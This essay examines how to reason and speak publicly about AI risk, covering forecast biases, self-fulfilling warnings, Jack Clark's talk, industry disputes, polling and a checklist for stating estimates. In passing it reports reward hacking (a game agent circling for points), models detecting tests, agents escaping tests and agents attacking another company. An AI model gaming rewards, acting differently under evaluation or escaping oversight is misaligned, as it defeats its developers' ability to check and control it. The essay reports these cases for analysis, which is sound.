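Some people treat every event as confirmation of what they already believe. A fearful person may say that an AI system's bad behaviour proves it is dangerous and that its good behaviour proves it is hiding something. A hopeful person may take an attack that does limited harm as proof that society can cope, and a year without attacks as proof that there was never a threat. Good behaviour can sometimes be deceptive, and limited harm can be reassuring. But if an attack raises someone's estimate of the danger, the absence of attacks must lower it at least a little.

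Readers can also easily count the same evidence several times. In November 2026 a reader could have seen METR's report, Cotra's essay, the AI Futures Project's new dates and Paul Christiano's lectures within a week. All four drew on METR's work at Anthropic, so they were not independent warnings. Suppose the report justifies doubling one's odds of catastrophe. A reader who starts at 10% should then move to 18%, but would reach 64% by doubling the odds once for each of the four.

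Some people change the standard after seeing the result. A sceptic may name a task that AI can't do, then decide once AI does it that the task never required intelligence. When a predicted date passes, an enthusiast or a pessimist may replace it with one just as far ahead. Either change could be an honest correction, since tests sometimes turn out to be easier than they looked and forecasters learn. It becomes an evasion when nobody mentions that the earlier claim failed.

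A change of tone can also be mistaken for a change of belief. A researcher who sounds much more worried than last year may have raised her estimate of the risk, come to expect advanced AI sooner, or decided that politicians will listen only to strong language. Bengio was unusually clear about his reasons when he named the mathematical work that had made him more hopeful.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* is a good example of how to admit a mistake. It revises an earlier estimate that, when results are easy to check, AI could handle software tasks about four times as long as those in METR's tests. The new estimate is around twenty times, and possibly well over a hundred. It also changes the forecast for progress in 2026 from a bit slower than in 2025 to a decent amount faster. Because it gives the old estimates, the new ones and the observation that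 prompted the change, readers can judge whether the revision went too far.

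## Speaking in public about hope and fear

A researcher who tells an audience that AI might kill everyone, or cure most diseases, changes what some listeners do. One student may decide to work on alignment, while another may conclude that nothing she does will matter. Investors may buy shares, and a senator may draft a bill. These reactions can alter the outcome, so a speaker has to consider a forecast's effects as well as its accuracy.

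### Forecasts that change what they predict

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, told a conference in Berkeley that AI would go much further than most people expected. In the published talk, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), he adds that the leading laboratories were "putting our money down on this prediction". They had spent tens of billions of dollars that year on infrastructure for training AI, and he expected them to spend hundreds of billions the next year. More computing power is one of the main causes of progress in AI, and a confident forecast of progress helps to attract the money to buy it. This makes the forecast partly self-fulfilling, though more spending won't produce progress if the method doesn't work.

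Beliefs about rivals can also be self-fulfilling. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said it sometimes felt as though there was "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that this can help justify pushing ahead. If two companies each expect the other to rush, both will rush and prove each other right. In his resignation post, Coxon also warned researchers against keeping their heads down because "it's happening anyway". A researcher may be right that her refusal alone would change little, but if thousands reason this way, their belief helps make the prediction true.

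A warning can have the opposite effect and defeat itself. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 30% if nobody talks about it, and each percentage point in a widely believed forecast leads to enough precautions to lower the risk by half a point. If the forecast is f, the risk becomes

r = 30 − 0.5f.

A forecaster who publishes a risk estimate of 30% lowers the risk to 15%, half what she forecast. Only a forecast of 20% remains accurate after publication.

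Now suppose a forecast frightens governments into racing each other, so that r = 10 + 0.5f. The only accurate forecast is again 20%, but publishing it has doubled the risk from 10%. Nobody knows the real relationship between forecast and risk, which may well differ from country to country. But the example shows that an honest, accurate number can do good or harm, depending on whether listeners respond by taking precautions or by rushing.

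Speakers can make a forecast conditional on how people respond. Dario Amodei has predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment as high as 20%, perhaps within five years. When Thompson (2026), in *What Is Anthropic Thinking?*, asked Clark whether he agreed, Clark said he didn't, because the result was "a choice". He said that if AI made the economy grow quickly, governments could use some of the money to create jobs in teaching and nursing and pay them better. His answer is a useful correction to a prediction that leaves governments out. But almost any outcome is a choice in this sense, and Clark didn't say how likely he thought people were to choose well.

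### Clark's case for holding both

Clark built his Berkeley talk around a childhood memory. He would see frightening shapes in his dark bedroom, then turn on the light and find a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, he said, people turn on the light and find real creatures, while others spend a lot of money to persuade them that the creatures are only clothes.

Clark used "technological optimism" to mean the belief that people can build AGI and that it might arrive soon. A person who expected AGI to kill everyone could be an optimist in that sense. Clark also said he was optimistic about people's ability to align AGI, which is closer to the usual meaning of optimism, but added that success wasn't certain. He said he had come to his view of the technology reluctantly, after a decade of watching new abilities appear as developers used more computing power.

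Clark's fear came partly from an experiment that he and Amodei described at OpenAI in 2016. They had trained an agent to play a boat-racing game by rewarding a high score. The boat never finished the race but went round in circles, hitting walls and catching fire, because it could collect the same points again and again. Clark thinks rewarding a language model for seeming helpful creates the same problem. He was also afraid because AI had begun to write parts of the tools and training systems for its successors, and he could not rule out that a later system would have its own ideas about how its successors should turn out.

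Clark also pointed to growing signs that models can detect when they are being tested. Ingram reports in *Should we be afraid of AI?* that an earlier Anthropic model scored below 4% on one measure of this, while the newer Sonnet 4.5 scored about 12%. Clark said his argument didn't depend on whether the models were really self-aware. Even if they were only imitating a person, he said, their developers could not fully explain or predict what was happening inside them.

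His hope and fear are compatible, because he is hopeful about what people can achieve and afraid of what happens if they fail. He clearly answered only two of the six questions for reading a public statement: what he based his view on and what he was asking for. He named no particular disaster, date or probability, so a listener couldn't tell whether he put the risk at 2% or 40%.

The image of the creature is the weakest part of the talk. Clark said that anyone who believes the creature isn't real is guaranteed to lose, but his critics dispute that anything like a creature exists. Ingram quotes one who replied that language models are engineered tools that predict the next token as intended, and that nobody calls air travel mysterious just because it is complex. This is a fair objection to the image, but it doesn't answer the example of the boat, which did what its training rewarded but not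 what its engineers wanted.

Clark's main request was for people in AI to listen. A relative of his wife, a schoolteacher, had told him about a nightmare in which she was stuck in traffic behind a robot car, screaming and honking, unable to do anything. He wanted his colleagues to spend less time convincing the public of particular dangers and more time listening to labour groups, social groups and religious leaders. He thought the public should then force companies to publish what they know about jobs, mental health and misaligned systems. He expected some kind of crisis, and thought governments would respond better if this information was already public.

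### Who gains from alarm and from reassurance

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, replied to Clark's post by saying that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that a company gets rules written to suit itself. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks also held the company mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

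The charge describes something that could happen. Suppose a safety law costs every developer $5 million a year. Thompson puts Anthropic's annual revenue in March 2026 at more than $20 billion, so it would pay about 0.025% of its revenue, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million would pay half. If Clark wanted such a law, frightening people would help Anthropic against smaller competitors. But the details of a proposal are better evidence of capture than the speaker's tone. Lawmakers can exempt small developers, and the disclosures Clark asked for would require Anthropic to publish information it might prefer to keep private.

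Sacks also has interests, as a venture capitalist who spoke for an administration that wanted fewer rules. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, calls his claim convenient for accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible. Alarming news also helps campaigners raise donations and journalists attract readers.

Founders can gain at least as easily from reassuring people as from alarming them, since reassurance leads customers to buy more and politicians to regulate less. Thompson pointed out to Clark that Henry Ford never advertised the deaths his cars would cause, and cited an NBC poll in which AI was less popular than every politician included. Clark answered that technology companies had lost people's trust by making overly rosy promises, especially about social media. Avoiding that mistake is a plausible reason for a company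 to admit risks, though it also serves the company's commercial interests.

Investors may hear a warning differently from voters, as a sign that the product is powerful. Anthropic's shares rose 17% above their offer price when they began trading on 19 November 2026. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) calls this both perverse and sensible. If the fears are wrong, investors keep their profits, and if everyone dies, it makes no difference what they bought. An investor who puts extinction at 20% can therefore ignore that risk when choosing between shares. The rise doesn't show that investors dismissed the warnings or that they were attracted by them.

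Almost everyone in this dispute has something to gain, so pointing to a motive can't settle it. A warning that costs the speaker money is better evidence that he believes it. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have owned any of his shares there. He still had shares in OpenAI, but he had publicly accused that company of acting irresponsibly too. This makes it hard to call his warning a sales pitch, but sincere people can be wrong. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was months away.

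### What colleagues say in private

Coxon also claimed that people in the industry are more afraid than they sound. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but he hears the same people express fear privately. If he is right, the public is getting estimates of the risk that are systematically too low.

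There is some evidence for this. Evan Hubinger publicly agreed that people at Anthropic believe AI could kill everyone. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's work on supervising systems too capable for people to check directly, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Joe Benton, another safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Axios reporters had talked to dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI over several months and found them increasingly "spooked". Coxon told WIRED that colleagues had used the words "endgame" and "crunch time", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*.

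This is good evidence that many people at Anthropic are afraid, but weaker evidence that they hide it. Hubinger, Marks and Benton all work on safety, and they stated their fears openly under their own names. Coxon published no messages or documents that would let readers compare what an executive says in private with what he tells reporters. He also wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed what was at stake, so even by his account, not all of "the people building AI" share the fear.

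Private remarks aren't necessarily more accurate either. People may talk about their worst fears to a worried friend and give a calmer, more considered estimate in an interview. Researchers could test Coxon's claim fairly cheaply with an anonymous survey. They would ask staff at several companies for a probability of extinction by a given date, group the answers by seniority, and compare them with what the companies' executives have said in public.

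Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, criticised the researcher for giving the public nothing to act on. His post named no project to shut down, proposed no law and described no specific misconduct, so she thought it more likely to create anxiety than change. She still valued the post because it might make it easier for others to speak. In later interviews, he did suggest a temporary ban on improving what models can do.

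The post had more than 150 million views within two days. Jan Leike's very similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million. Forlini thinks the attack on Hugging Face had already made people more anxious about AI. Lichtenberg suggests two other explanations: people were already angry about data centres, and there may have been an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, so they repeat it more. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who described this process, accept that it can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. So the size of the audience is no reason to believe Coxon more than Leike.

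### What happens to the listeners

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares presented the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard. He spoke for about 13 minutes, answered questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, a physics lecturer, for another 35, and then took questions from the audience. Soares and Kestin wrote up the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

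About 180 people came, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after. Each chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI causes extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies carry on largely unimpeded. Their mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their answer, 6 lowered it and 54 kept it the same.

| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change in percentage points |
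|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The median rose from 50% to 70%, which sounds much more dramatic than the change in the mean. But the survey offered only ranges, so the median could only stay the same or jump to the middle of another range. The share of people who put the risk at 40% or more rose only from 57% to 65%. The drop among experts came from two people.

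The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, so its 50.5% is weak evidence of what the public thinks. No comparison group heard a different talk, and nobody asked the audience again a month later. Some people may have felt obliged to give the speaker a higher number, although the survey was anonymous. Soares was also testing the effect of his own lecture. The results do suggest that newcomers' views are easy to change. They also became more confident in their estimates, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, though an hour's discussion of something nobody can calculate should perhaps have made them less confident.

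In three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States, participants stayed highly concerned about the harm AI does now even after reading dramatic warnings about extinction. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports these results, which count against the common complaint that such warnings distract people from present harm. They are much stronger evidence than the Harvard survey, though they concern what people worry about, not what they do.

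Frightening people and moving them to act may require different messages. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that extinction warnings have not produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect the danger with their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health. Several of them work for organisations that try to influence public opinion, so they know the practical problem well, but their tests measured how people reacted to the messages, not whether people then acted.

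*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) tested emotional, personalised letters about climate change on American parents. The letters increased empathy but did not consistently change what the parents did. None of these experiments compared hopeful with fearful messages about AI and then checked which group did more, so any claim about whether hope or fear motivates people better is a guess.

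### The public and the experts

The public is much less optimistic than the experts. In surveys that Pew Research Center published in April 2025, 56% of AI experts and 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025) also reports that 51% of adults were more concerned than excited, compared with 15% of experts. Company experts were more positive than university experts, by 63% to 55%. This eight-point gap is far smaller than the 39-point gap between experts and the public, so working for an AI company explains little of the experts' optimism. University researchers may still be hopeful about their field because they chose it.

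When Pew asked the public again in February 2026, 16% expected AI to be good for society and 40% expected it to be bad, according to Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026). A newer survey of experts might show a different gap between experts and the public.

Polls find different levels of fear about extinction depending on the question. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos in which 33% saw a *high risk* of extinction. These results are compatible, because a person can be concerned about something she considers unlikely.

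Other dangers seem more pressing to most people. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) collected hopes and fears from 330 Americans, and 144 of the answers were about losing jobs and 49 about AI becoming uncontrollable. Even in the Quinnipiac poll, 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own.

Fear of extinction has also become more partisan. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and 2026, the share of American liberals concerned about it rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Both groups lived through the same events, so political loyalty probably explains part of the difference. A speaker who attacks one party's AI policy may now alienate half the audience before giving any evidence.

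The leaders of AI companies also need public trust, whether they want to warn people or calm them, but Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in these leaders.

### Whether to stress hope

Suppose an alignment researcher thinks catastrophe is 60% likely and is about to address 200 students. She fears that if she shares her estimate, the best of them will choose other careers, which would make things worse. She could instead tell them she is sure people will solve the problem.

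The argument for doing so is that people try harder when morale is high, and the outcome depends on their effort. A football coach whose team is losing 3–0 at half-time doesn't recite the odds, and people don't consider him dishonest for leaving them out. Clark's talk was partly meant to raise morale in this way. He closed by expressing joy that so many people were paying attention and his belief that they would find a solution together.

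But the players can see the score, whereas the students rely on the researcher to tell them how large the risk is. Some of those students may later advise a government, which needs an estimate of the risk to decide which precautions are worthwhile. In the earlier example, a halt was worthwhile only if the risk was above 10%. An adviser who believed it was 12% but said 5% to keep spirits up would have changed the decision.

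Understating an estimate also stops working once people expect it. If audiences learn that experts halve their estimates in public, they will double whatever they hear. An expert who believes 20% and says 10% then gains nothing, and an honest colleague who says 20% leaves her audience believing 40%. This is why Coxon's claim about private fear is so damaging if true.

The researcher can do better by telling the students that she thinks catastrophe is more likely than not, and then describing a problem that three people could make progress on this year. They have good reason to work even if the odds are bad, because cutting the risk from 60% to 59% saves as many lives as cutting it from 10% to 9%. Her encouragement is honest as long as she believes the work would help reduce the risk.

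A speaker can focus on cures or on dangers without deceiving anyone, provided she would give the same estimate of AI's long-run outcome to any listener who asked. The same rule applies to the advice from Trippenbach and colleagues. A campaigner who worries about unemployment should talk about it. But if her real worry is extinction and she mentions only jobs, she may win support for wage subsidies that do nothing to prevent it.

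### A checklist and two rewrites

Before making a claim about the long-run outcome of AI, a speaker can go through these points.

- Name an outcome that somebody could later recognise.
- Give a date.
- State the condition, and give a second probability for what happens if it isn't met.
- Explain the basis, and admit it if the number is a judgement.
- Name an observation that would change the estimate, and say how far it would move either way.
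- Say what listeners should do, and what the speaker stands to gain.
- Check that the number is the one the speaker would give a colleague in private.

Imagine that the head of an AI company says, "People have feared every new technology, and AI will turn out fine." He could say this instead:

"I think there is a 3% chance that AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity by 2050, if outside examiners test the strongest models and governments can stop a dangerous one. Without those checks I would say 8%. Both numbers are my own judgement. My main reason is that organisations usually take decades to hand important work to new machines, which leaves time to correct mistakes. I will raise the 3% to 6% if agents escape from tests at two more leading companies by the end of 2027, and lower it to 2% if they don't. I want governments to pay for the examiners. I sell AI, so a halt would cost me money."

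A listener can now check whether his numbers are consistent. If his overall estimate is 3%, and it would be 6% with those further escapes and 2% without them, he must give the escapes a 25% chance. Many people would find that too low after the incidents of 2026, but they couldn't have objected to it from his original sentence.

A campaigner says, "AI will kill us all by the end of the decade." Her version might become:

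"I think there is a 15% chance that AI systems permanently take control from people by the end of 2035, if companies keep racing under present rules. I would say 4% if a treaty stopped the training of more capable systems. These numbers are my own judgement. Nobody has a tested plan for controlling systems far more capable than we are, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked another company before OpenAI noticed. If independent examiners show by the end of 2028 that the goals developers train into a model reliably survive in much more capable successors, I will go down to 10%. If they don't, I will go up to 16%. I want governments to start negotiating the treaty, and my organisation raises money by campaigning for it."

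She rewrote the claim, moving the deadline by five years and replacing death with loss of control, presumably because she found she couldn't defend the original. The two speakers still disagree, but by much less than their slogans suggested. If no new checks are introduced, he puts the risk at 8% by 2050 and she puts it at 15% by 2035. They could usefully argue about how fast companies will hand over important work to AI.

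Neither statement would fit in a headline, and reporters will cut both. It helps to put the most important parts into one sentence that is hard to quote in part, such as "If companies keep racing, I think there is a 15% chance that AI permanently takes control from people by 2035."
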